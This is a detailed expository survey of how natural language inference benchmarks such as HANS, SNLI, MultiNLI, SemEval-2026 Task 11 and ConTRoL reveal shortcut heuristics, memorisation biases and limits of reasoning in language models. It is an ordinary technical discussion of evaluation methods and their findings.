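| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

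Each is a narrower version of the one above it. "The actor danced" appears word for word in its premise but is not a grammatical unit there, because the doctor danced. "The artist slept" is a complete clause in its premise, but the word "if" leaves open whether it is true.

Training on MultiNLI favors these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in its training set that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule about negation to handle these pairs and still keep the heuristic.

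For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being odd. When a pair depended on how a verb can be used, they picked verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant use. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would get 50%. The researchers counted a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

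They tested four models trained on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which receives the grammatical structure of each sentence; and BERT.

| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, entailment correct | HANS, non-entailment correct: overlap | subsequence | constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
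| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The breakdown by label shows that BERT answered "entailment" for almost every pair in HANS, which left its overall accuracy at about 55%, close to chance. It did best on a few constructions. For example, it rejected 39% of the pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It rejected none of the pairs in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

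Crowd workers also found the pairs difficult, averaging 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

HANS is strong evidence that the models used word overlap, because almost all their errors were the ones overlap predicts. It does not show that overlap accounts for their MultiNLI scores. The 2,419 pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted for or against the overlap heuristic are about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set. A milder preference for shared words could affect many more pairs, but HANS doesn't measure that.

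Despite these errors, BERT may have been able to represent the difference between "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". Other tests had found that it tracks subjects and verbs well. When McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, its accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in all six groups. Its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.1% before and 84.4% after).

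To check whether BERT had just memorized the templates, the researchers also left some out of the extra training data. It still rejected 98% of pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", even though it hadn't trained on that template. But when they left out passive premises that entail the hypothesis, it got all of those wrong. It had trained only on passives that don't entail the hypothesis, and had apparently learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

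### Changing one word

An earlier test by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, also uses premises and hypotheses with high overlap. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, as SNLI assumes. Every replacement word appeared in SNLI's training data. Crowd workers checked the labels, and estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

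The models were much less accurate on the new pairs than on SNLI's. Decomposable Attention's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 51.9%, and ESIM's from 87.9% to 65.6%. Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of word. ESIM labelled 96.1% of the pairs with different colours correctly, but only 21.0% of those with different ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th". On synonyms, where the answer is entailment, it scored 99.7%.

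Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models did well on synonyms because the two sentences were nearly identical, not because they recognized the synonyms. This fits the pattern HANS later revealed. But 87% of the pairs are contradictions, and identifying those requires knowing which words exclude each other. ESIM seems to have learned these exclusions one word pair at a time. It scored 40.2% on replacements it had never seen in a training contradiction, 70.6% on those seen one to four times, and 98.5% on those seen at least 100 times.

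A version of ESIM that could look up relations between words in WordNet, a lexical database, scored 83.5%, so much of the original model's failure came from gaps in its knowledge of words. The original model probably relied on word overlap when it didn't know how two words were related, which is a more limited problem than ignoring meaning altogether.

### Shuffling the words

If a model judges a pair mainly by its words, its labels should stay mostly the same when the words are shuffled. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, gave models trained on MultiNLI 100 shuffled versions of each test pair. They shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately and left no word in its original position.

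The abstract reports that for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave the gold label to at least one shuffled version. We can learn little from this, because a model that guessed at random would almost certainly hit the gold label at least once in 100 attempts. The average is more informative. For pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in their normal order, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. It usually assigned those labels high probability, so they weren't lucky guesses.

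A pure bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it would keep its label after every shuffle and never correct a mistake. RoBERTa, however, gave the gold label to about 38% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had originally got wrong. None of the models behaved strictly like a bag of words, though some older networks came closer. InferSent, a recurrent network, kept the correct label 84.2% of the time.

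The correct response to a shuffled sentence pair is unclear. Sinha and colleagues point out that a shuffled sentence arguably has no meaning and so entails nothing, but a reader can often guess what the original said. One of their hypotheses is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", and hardly any arrangement of those words suggests a different scene. Two experts who labelled 200 shuffled pairs scored 58.1% and 37.8%, which shows that people can't reliably recover the answers. RoBERTa's perfect score on the same pairs is uninformative, because the researchers picked only pairs it got right.

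The experiment supports the claim that word choice alone was enough for many of RoBERTa's correct answers. It doesn't show that RoBERTa ignored the premise, because shuffling kept all of the premise's words. Ordinary NLI training had never penalized a model for accepting scrambled sentences, and as with HANS, further training changed the behaviour. When Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs, the share of pairs with at least one accepted shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) got a similar effect by adding a label for invalid input.

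### Editing the premise

All of these tests were designed to find failures. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) instead tested whether a model could get the right answer when cues in the hypothesis favored the wrong one (*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*).

They begin with a thought experiment in which a teacher trains two students on examples that contain giveaway cues. The first student sees the examples without their premises and has to rely on the cues, while the second sees the premises too and may still learn to do the task properly. We therefore can't infer what the second student has learned from the first student's success.

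The analogy shows that the presence of cues does not prove that they are used. It is less helpful for predicting what a network will do, because a person would usually understand the purpose of the task, while training rewards a network for matching labels by any means. Determining whether a network uses the cues therefore requires an experiment.

Srikanth and Rudinger selected SNLI test items that were likely to contain cues because a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled them correctly. They then kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one item, the original premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. One researcher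 edited the items and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Their labels agreed substantially (Cohen's kappa of 0.78).

The model under test was an ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI, with an accuracy of 91% on the original test set. There were 50 edited items for each change of label:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
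| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16%, well below chance, as expected of a model that mostly predicts the label the hypothesis suggests. RoBERTa clearly used the premise and often predicted a different label from the one the cue suggested.

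Where an edited premise had turned a neutral pair into an entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time and often still answered "neutral". In those pairs, the edited premise has to confirm every detail that the worker had added to the hypothesis, so the low score could come from the cue, from the difficulty of checking so many details, or from both. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some errors in a companion experiment to strong cues that overrode the new context, and they accept that cues can and do produce models with exploitable heuristics. Their results refute the claim that the model relied only on the cues, at least for SNLI and one version of RoBERTa, but it may still have relied on them in part.

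### Swapping in unrelated premises

Writing new premises by hand limits a study to a few hundred items. Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing each premise with one taken at random from another item. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the correct label should be "neutral", or "not entailed" in a dataset with two labels. Among the pairs that a model had originally labelled as something else, they measured the percentage for which its answer changed, which they call the model's attentiveness.

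They tested 12 fine-tuned language models on three NLI datasets:

| Dataset | Attentiveness | Best hypothesis-only score | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 97–100% | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| WANLI | 98–100% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| MultiNLI | 47–82% | 61.7% | 35.4% |

(The attentiveness figures leave out models that had failed to learn the task.)

On MultiNLI, which has the strongest cues of the three, even accurate models often kept their answer when the premise was no longer related to the hypothesis. DeBERTa-large labelled 91.3% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs correctly, but its attentiveness was only 68.6%, meaning that in nearly a third of cases it still answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for two unrelated sentences. The hypothesis must have strongly influenced those answers.

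RTE has no separate label for contradiction, which might make it easier for a model to change its answer correctly. But WANLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, and models trained on it were almost perfectly attentive, so the difference seems to lie in the data. Strong cues don't always lead to reliance. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, partial-input models, which weren't given the proper passage, scored as high as 98.5%, yet models trained on the full input had an attentiveness of about 98% or more. This comparison is a little less striking than it looks, because the researchers trained the partial-input models on unrelated passages with the answer inserted.

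The study excludes SNLI because, when the researchers checked 50 SNLI pairs with swapped premises, "neutral" was the right label for only 70%. SNLI's premises are captions, and its labels assume that both sentences describe the same event. Under that assumption, a caption about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking over rough ground.

Srikanth and Rudinger's study and the later one by Elazar and colleagues disagree less than the later paper suggests. Elazar and colleagues summarize the earlier study as finding "no reliance" on cues, and their own as finding that reliance depends on the data and the model. In both studies, though, the model usually responded to the premise and sometimes didn't. RoBERTa-base gave the right answer for 73% of edited SNLI premises in the earlier study, and the same kind of model changed its answer for 73% of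 swapped MultiNLI premises in the later one. The tests measure different things, so the matching percentages are a coincidence.

Here too, more training data fixed the measured problem. Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises, labelled "neutral", to MultiNLI's training set. The attentiveness of T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The two versions would look identical on a leaderboard, although the original overlooked swapped premises far more often.

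### What using the premise shows

A model can't draw inferences from a premise it ignores, so using the premise is necessary for reasoning on this task. Srikanth and Rudinger say that it isn't sufficient. A model can use the premise only to check which words it shares with the hypothesis. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share enough words would fail HANS, but it would do well on the attentiveness test, as Elazar and colleagues point out, because two random sentences rarely share many words.

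Even a proper comparison of the two sentences may involve very little reasoning. In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2022) built a system that divides each hypothesis into short phrases and has BERT compare each one with the premise separately. The system answers "contradiction" if the premise contradicts any phrase, "neutral" if it contradicts none but at least one is neutral, and "entailment" otherwise. For the hypothesis that a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard, the premise confirms everything except the surfboard, so the answer is "neutral".

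This system scored 90.33% on SNLI, compared with 90.77% for an ordinary BERT that read the whole hypothesis at once. It judged some groups of neighbouring phrases as well as single phrases, and Stacey and colleagues warn that cues within a phrase could still influence its decisions. But it never used its judgment of one phrase as a premise for judging another, so a model can reach about 90% on SNLI without multi-step reasoning.

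## What large language models do with entailment pairs

The models in those experiments all learned the task by training on labelled pairs. A large language model can attempt it without any change to its parameters, from a prompt that describes the task, gives a premise and a hypothesis, and perhaps includes a few solved examples. So few examples can't teach it that "sleeping" is associated with the contradiction label, so it may not have learned SNLI's artifacts, although its pretraining data may have included the dataset.

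A large language model draws on information retained from its training text. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model may get this right only because its training text included who owns YouTube. If the two sentences swap places, the same kind of information misleads the model. Google did buy YouTube, but "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail that, because Google could have built the site itself.

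### Remembered facts

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this effect in three models that are now old: LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the premise and hypothesis each state a relation between the same two things, and kept the pairs where entailment runs in only one direction. Each prompt included four solved examples, because the models did badly without any. The experiment had four steps:

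1. Ask the model whether the hypothesis, on its own, is true, false or unknown.
2. Replace the relation in the premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of things. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis is still "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
3. Ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis. The right answer is now almost always no.
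4. Compare how often the model wrongly says yes when it holds the hypothesis true and when it does not.

LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when it had labeled the hypothesis true as when it had not. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. A manual check found that 9.6% of their random premises did entail the hypothesis, but these accidental entailments could explain the gap only if they were much more common among the hypotheses the models had labeled true.

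Names seem to trigger what the model has memorised. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid if Helsinki replaces India and apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 correctly identified 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names. When these were replaced with other names of the same type, it identified 66.5% if the new names were rarely mentioned and 55.3% if they were common. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

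### Word frequency

The same study found a second bias, based on word frequency rather than facts. Specific words are generally rarer than general ones. For example, people write "sprint" less often than "run", and sprinting entails running. A system could therefore guess "entailment" whenever the premise uses the rarer expression. General words such as "animal" became a cue in SNLI because of how workers wrote hypotheses, but this frequency pattern exists across English, so a model can learn it without seeing any NLI data.

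McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words in books. They again used random premises, but this time replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X" to keep the models from relying on remembered facts. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm a false entailment when the premise's relation was rarer than the hypothesis's.

To measure how the biases affected scores, the researchers separated the pairs where a bias suggests the gold label from those where it suggests the wrong one. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) later did the same for attestation bias with two newer models, which were given no solved examples. The scores below are for Levy/Holt, on a scale where 0 is no better than a trivial classifier and 100 is perfect.

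| Model | Study | Memory suggests the right label | Memory suggests the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | McKenna and colleagues | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | McKenna and colleagues | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | McKenna and colleagues | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Liu and colleagues | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Liu and colleagues | 81.1 | 0.0 |

The frequency bias lowered the scores of the three older models by only about ten points each. On the pairs from the first RTE challenge, the attestation gap ranged from 37 points for GPT-3.5 to 4 for PaLM, so its size depends heavily on the dataset.

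Memory of particular facts probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. When Liu and colleagues replaced the names with types such as "medicine" and "disease", the models had no specific fact to recall, yet their scores on the difficult pairs rose only to 0.5 and 2.4. Another possible cause is general plausibility, since "a medicine cures a disease" sounds true whichever medicine it is.

Their remedy uses the bias. The model first writes new versions of the premise by replacing the things it mentions, so that each version states something the model would label true. "Lions are fed on hay" might become "Cows are fed on hay". The model then predicts whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, and the system averages about ten answers. Llama 3's score rose from 36.7 to 50.9 on the full test and from 0 to 23.8 on the difficult pairs. But the method made the frequency bias worse,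 because the model tends to produce popular examples.

None of these models is current. Newer evidence comes from a closely related question, whether a believable conclusion makes an argument look valid.

### Validity and plausibility in 2026

SemEval, a yearly series of language technology competitions, tested this in early 2026. Its Task 11 uses syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. The gold label is "valid" or "invalid" in the logician's sense, and a separate label records whether the argument fits what people know about the world. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow from them.

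The first subtask is in English. The second adds irrelevant premises, and the system must also identify which premises the conclusion needs. The third and fourth repeat these tests in twelve languages, including Swahili and Telugu, but the training data is only in English.

The organisers divide the items into four groups: valid and plausible (*vp*), valid and implausible (*vi*), not valid but plausible (*np*), and neither (*ni*). The content effect is the average of four differences in accuracy:

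CE = ¼ ( |*vp* − *vi*| + |*np* − *ni*| + |*vp* − *np*| + |*vi* − *ni*| )

Suppose a model scores 98%, 90%, 88% and 96% on the four groups, in that order. The differences are 8, 8, 10 and 6, so the content effect is 8. It scores lowest where plausibility and validity conflict, as a model that confuses the two would.

The content effect can be above zero even when plausibility doesn't affect a model's accuracy, because the last two differences compare valid with invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that scored 100% on valid arguments and 90% on invalid ones, whatever their content, would have a content effect of 5 only because it answered "valid" too often.

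At least nine of the 35 entries in the first subtask had perfect accuracy and no content effect. One of them, described in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." An ordinary program then checked whether that form was on a list of the 24 valid forms, out of 256 possible. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also reached a perfect score with a list of this kind.

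Both systems used the language model to identify the argument's form and the table to determine whether it was valid. Recovering that form from varied wording is an achievement, but it leaves open whether the model could have judged validity itself. Other teams changed the model's training instead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned a small open model on syllogisms that used placeholders instead of real things, and it scored 96.34%. The system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which relied on synthetic training data, had perfect scores on the second and third subtasks.

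Two teams also measured how models did without help. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs.

| System | Items | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | 191 test items | 98.43% | 2.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash rewrites, table decides | 191 test items | 100% | 0 |
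| Qwen3 4B, asked directly | 500 training items | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| Qwen3 4B writes formulas, Prover9 decides | 500 training items | 95.83% | 2.28 |
| Qwen3 4B writes formulas and judges them | 500 training items | 79.22% | 20.21 |

The small model translated the arguments into logic much better than it evaluated them. Its formulas still contained words like "animal", which may be why judging the formulas did not reduce the content effect.

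Gemini's 2.13 is a different matter. The test has only about 48 items per group, so one mistake moves a group's accuracy by two points. Kartáč and colleagues worked out the content effect to expect from chance alone, for a model that is equally accurate on all four groups:

expected CE ≈ 200 × √( *a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*) )

Here *a* is the accuracy as a fraction and *N* is the number of items per group. For Gemini's accuracy and 48 items, the result is about 2.0, so the measured 2.13 is no evidence of bias. For Qwen3 4B asked directly, with about 125 items per group, chance would give about 3.7, far below the measured 14.67. Kartáč and colleagues simulated the first subtask and found that only four submissions had a content effect distinguishable from an unbiased model's.

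The official ranking obscures this because it divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), which penalizes even small effects severely. A system that made one mistake in 191 items had a combined score of 57.68, compared with 100 for a system that made none.

Muhamad and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes preferred plausible conclusions. Their example is the argument "No bikes are cars; all bikes are vehicles; therefore, some vehicles are bikes." Gemini answered "valid", but the gold label is "invalid". The competition assumes existential import, so "all bikes are vehicles" implies that there are some bikes, and the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues discuss a training item with the same structure and explain that it is logically valid but lacks the proper form of a syllogism. Gemini's answer was therefore logically correct, and the example doesn't show plausibility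 bias.

They also found mistakes in the training labels. Of the 21 errors their system made on the 500 training items, ten came from wrong gold labels, nine came from ambiguities about which kind of logic applied, and only two were clearly the system's fault. The organisers seem to have removed the outright label errors from the test set.

In 2026, the content effect was still large in a 4-billion-parameter model but too small to detect in Gemini 3 Flash on short English syllogisms. Gemini had more trouble with irrelevant premises and other languages. With irrelevant premises and without the table, its accuracy was 95.78% in English and 86.98% across the twelve languages. These results don't settle whether such models still have attestation bias, because the syllogisms are about general categories, while McKenna and colleagues tested remembered facts about named people and places.

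### Scores on the standard datasets

Developers of large language models mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found only one major release paper that included any, the GPT-3 paper. They examined whether the old tests were still useful.

One study tested six base models, which had no further training to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models and three came from the French company Mistral. The datasets were SNLI, MultiNLI, the word-overlap test HANS, the third and hardest round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible explanation of two observations. On every dataset except αNLI, the models did poorly without solved examples. One example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten examples.

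When given examples, the best models scored 80% to 90% on some of the datasets, but none passed 70% on Adversarial NLI. Larger models generally beat smaller ones of the same family by a clear margin. The exception was αNLI, where Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did about as well as its 405-billion-parameter model.

High scores could also come from contamination, the presence of test items in the pretraining text. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in that text, and marked the test items that shared a sequence of eight tokens with it. The difference between accuracy on all items and accuracy on the unmarked ones was negligible.

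This is reassuring, with two reservations. The smaller of the two models never scored above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it had no high score that contamination could explain. And many SNLI hypotheses have fewer than eight tokens, so a match may come from the caption alone, which is also public elsewhere and doesn't reveal the label.

The researchers then read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong. All of them involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation. In one case, 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI chose the same label as the model. In another, the majority chose the model's label over the original gold label.

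A review of errors alone can't show that ambiguity caused them. Many MultiNLI pairs are open to interpretation, including some where the model's answer matched the reference label, and Madaan and colleagues give an example. It would have helped to review 40 correct answers as well, without knowing which answers were correct. Still, if nearly all the remaining errors are arguable, a higher score would mostly mean closer agreement with one group of annotators.

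The 70% score on Adversarial NLI comes from base models from 2024, so it doesn't show the limit of what models can do now. Developers rarely publish such scores, so there is no good public record of how far later models have exceeded it. MultiNLI and SNLI are close to saturated in practice, because disputed labels account for so much of the remaining error.

Even so, prompted models do not always score highly on SNLI. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to reason step by step on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. Gemini 2.5 scored 66.67% and GPT-5-nano 65.12%, while the older GPT-4o-mini scored 86.05%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 129 pairs, but the gap of about 20 points is too large to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.48%, worse than random guessing among three labels.

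Llama 3 8B, a close relative of that last model, reached 85.2% on a larger SNLI sample when the prompt included twelve solved examples. The versions and prompts differ, but a gap of more than 60 points is hard to attribute to reasoning ability. The examples may have shown the model the assumptions behind SNLI's labels, such as that both sentences describe the same event. Without that assumption, many of the pairs labeled as contradictions look neutral.

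### Splitting the hypothesis into small claims

The score of 85.2% comes from a study that looked beyond accuracy. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, asked whether a model's label for a pair agrees with its own judgments about the parts of the hypothesis. In one SNLI item, two young men climb a tree, one of them far out on a limb and clutching a white helmet. The hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee". It breaks down into small claims, which the paper calls atoms:

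| Atom | Relation to the premise |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | Entailment |
| The two people are brothers. | Neutral |
| There are people climbing a tree. | Entailment |
| They are climbing it for a purpose. | Neutral |
| The purpose is to get something. | Neutral |
| The thing they want to get is a Frisbee. | Neutral |

Nothing here conflicts with the premise, but several atoms go beyond it, so the whole hypothesis should be neutral. A model that labels the whole pair an entailment but labels "brothers" neutral is inconsistent, whatever the gold label is. Srikanth and Rudinger checked for this inconsistency with much the same rules that Stacey and colleagues' system used to combine its labels for phrases. An entailment needs every atom to be entailed, a contradiction needs at least one contradicted atom, and a neutral label needs at least one neutral atom and no contradicted ones.

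Researchers used a language model to split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test pairs into smaller claims, called atoms. Each model under test first judged which atoms followed from the hypothesis, and the researchers evaluated it only on those.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, all pairs | When its label was right | When its label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% |
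| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% |

In 10% to 20% of the cases where a model chose the gold label, its judgments of the atoms did not support that label. The most accurate model was not the most consistent, so measuring consistency provides information that accuracy alone does not.

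The mistake was often in the model's judgments of the atoms. Every model did worse when Srikanth and Rudinger computed the label for each pair from the model's judgments of the atoms than when it judged the whole hypothesis. They suggest that atoms can be harder to judge, and some are oddly worded, such as "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree," which a crowd worker would be unlikely to write.

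The rule for contradictions is also not a law of logic. Suppose the premise is that Ann has either a cat or a dog, but not both, and the hypothesis is that she has a cat and a dog. Each half of the hypothesis is neutral on its own, but together they contradict the premise, so a perfect reasoner would break the rule. The rule for neutral pairs has a similar problem when "entailment" means "very likely", because several claims can each be very likely while their combination is not. The first problem seldom arises with captions, but the second may well arise.

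A model can also easily be consistent without understanding anything. If it answered "entailment" to every question, it would never break a rule. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones, provided the atoms are sensible.

### Ranking models and measuring reasoning

Madaan and colleagues conclude that NLI tests are still useful for developing models because the scores separate large models from small ones, rise during training, and leave room for improvement. Larger models' label probabilities came closer to the spread of human answers in ChaosNLI, but no model matched human answers nearly as closely as one group of people matched another.

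Researchers also still use the datasets to compare methods. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, used SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK to test a new way of connecting a language model to a logic solver. They held the other parts of the system fixed, so a rise in accuracy was evidence that the new part helped.

These are sound uses, but a test can tell models apart without measuring reasoning. A vocabulary quiz would also separate a model with 8 billion parameters from one with 405 billion. The important question is whether models rank in the same order on NLI as on tasks that clearly need deduction. Hu and colleagues make this comparison possible by giving the same models questions from ProofWriter, in which a system must work out what follows from a list of facts and rules.

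| Model | e-SNLI | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.05% | 54.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.67% | 88.44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65.12% | 100% |

The order reverses completely among these three models, so the one with the highest SNLI score was the worst at deduction. The test sets were small, though, and across all seven models the two scores are somewhat related, since the weaker open models tended to do badly on both.

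The case for NLI as a reasoning test is therefore weaker for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. A fine-tuned model has at least learned what the labels mean in its dataset. A prompted model can lose points by applying a stricter standard than the annotators did, and can gain them because it has memorized that the hypothesis is true. Sentence pairs are still useful for detecting specific faults, as in the random-premise experiment, where the researchers knew in advance how a model relying on memory would answer.

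## Whether skill on sentence pairs carries over to passages

The 2025 survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes NLI as "directly assessing a model's reasoning ability". But people mostly want systems that reason over longer texts, such as contracts, witness statements or scientific reports. That ability is harder to measure, so a sentence-pair score serves as a proxy for it. The score is useful if it predicts how well a system reasons over the longer texts.

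Skill on sentence pairs could carry over to passages in two ways. Models that do better on sentence pairs might also do better on passages, or a model that has learned to label sentence pairs might be able to label passages without further training. Either can be true without the other. For example, scores on sentence pairs might predict which models will do well on passages even if all of them need further training first. To test either one, researchers need passages with the same three labels as the sentence pairs.

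### Exam questions as entailment pairs

For *Natural Language Inference in Context*, Liu and colleagues built such a dataset, ConTRoL ("Contextual Reasoning over Long Texts"), from practice tests they found online. The tests prepare people for police recruitment, medical school admission, and jobs at companies that give applicants a verbal reasoning test. The candidate reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or "cannot say". Liu and colleagues converted these answers to entailment, contradiction and neutral. For instance, one passage reports which new television shows were still on the air by January, and the statement that viewers prefer sitcoms to dramas is neutral.

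ConTRoL has 8,325 pairs but only 1,970 passages, so each passage comes with about four hypotheses. The premises average 452 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. Half are single paragraphs, averaging 148 words, and the other half have several paragraphs and average 757. The researchers sorted the test items into five types:

- Logical reasoning (36.2%): evaluating an argument made in ordinary language.
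- Information integration (32.6%): finding and combining facts from different paragraphs.
- Coreferential reasoning (26.0%): keeping track of which expressions refer to the same thing.
- Analytical reasoning (12.8%): working out what a set of facts and rules requires, allows or forbids.
- Temporal and mathematical reasoning (12.4%): ordering events and calculating.

The shares add up to 120%, although the paper counts each pair only under its most important type, so they are rough at best.

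Liu and colleagues chose exams because crowd workers take shortcuts and struggle to write items with complex logic. Professional test writers have a reason to make the wrong answers tempting, because they want to separate good candidates from weak ones.

### The results of 2020

The main experiments used BART, a pretrained language model from Facebook, and several similar models. All scores are for the test set of about 800 items.

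| Model | Trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BART | SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI | 45.0% |
| BART | ConTRoL | 56.3% |
| BART | The three NLI datasets, then ConTRoL | 61.0% |
| XLNet | ConTRoL | 54.9% |
| BERT-large | ConTRoL | 50.6% |
| Longformer | ConTRoL | 49.9% |
| RoBERTa | ConTRoL | 45.9% |
| People | | 87.1% |

The human score of 87.1% is the average of four people, two postgraduate students and two with doctorates, on 300 of the items. The paper also gives a human "ceiling" of 94.4%, which counts an item as solved if at least one of the four got it right. Four people guessing independently would reach 80% by that measure, so the average is the fairer comparison. All four missed the remaining 5.6%, or about 17 items, and the answer key may be wrong or debatable for some of them.

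The first row is the most direct test of whether the skill carries over. BART had trained on more than a million short pairs but labelled fewer than half of the exam items correctly, so that training had prepared it poorly for passages.

BART's low score on ConTRoL doesn't show that it had learned no reasoning, because a change of dataset lowers accuracy even when the premises stay short. The recurrent network trained on SNLI, for example, lost accuracy when it was tested on MultiNLI. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a similar loss for BERT. ConTRoL's labels also come from exam answer keys, while BART had learned the label "neutral" from crowd workers' annotations.

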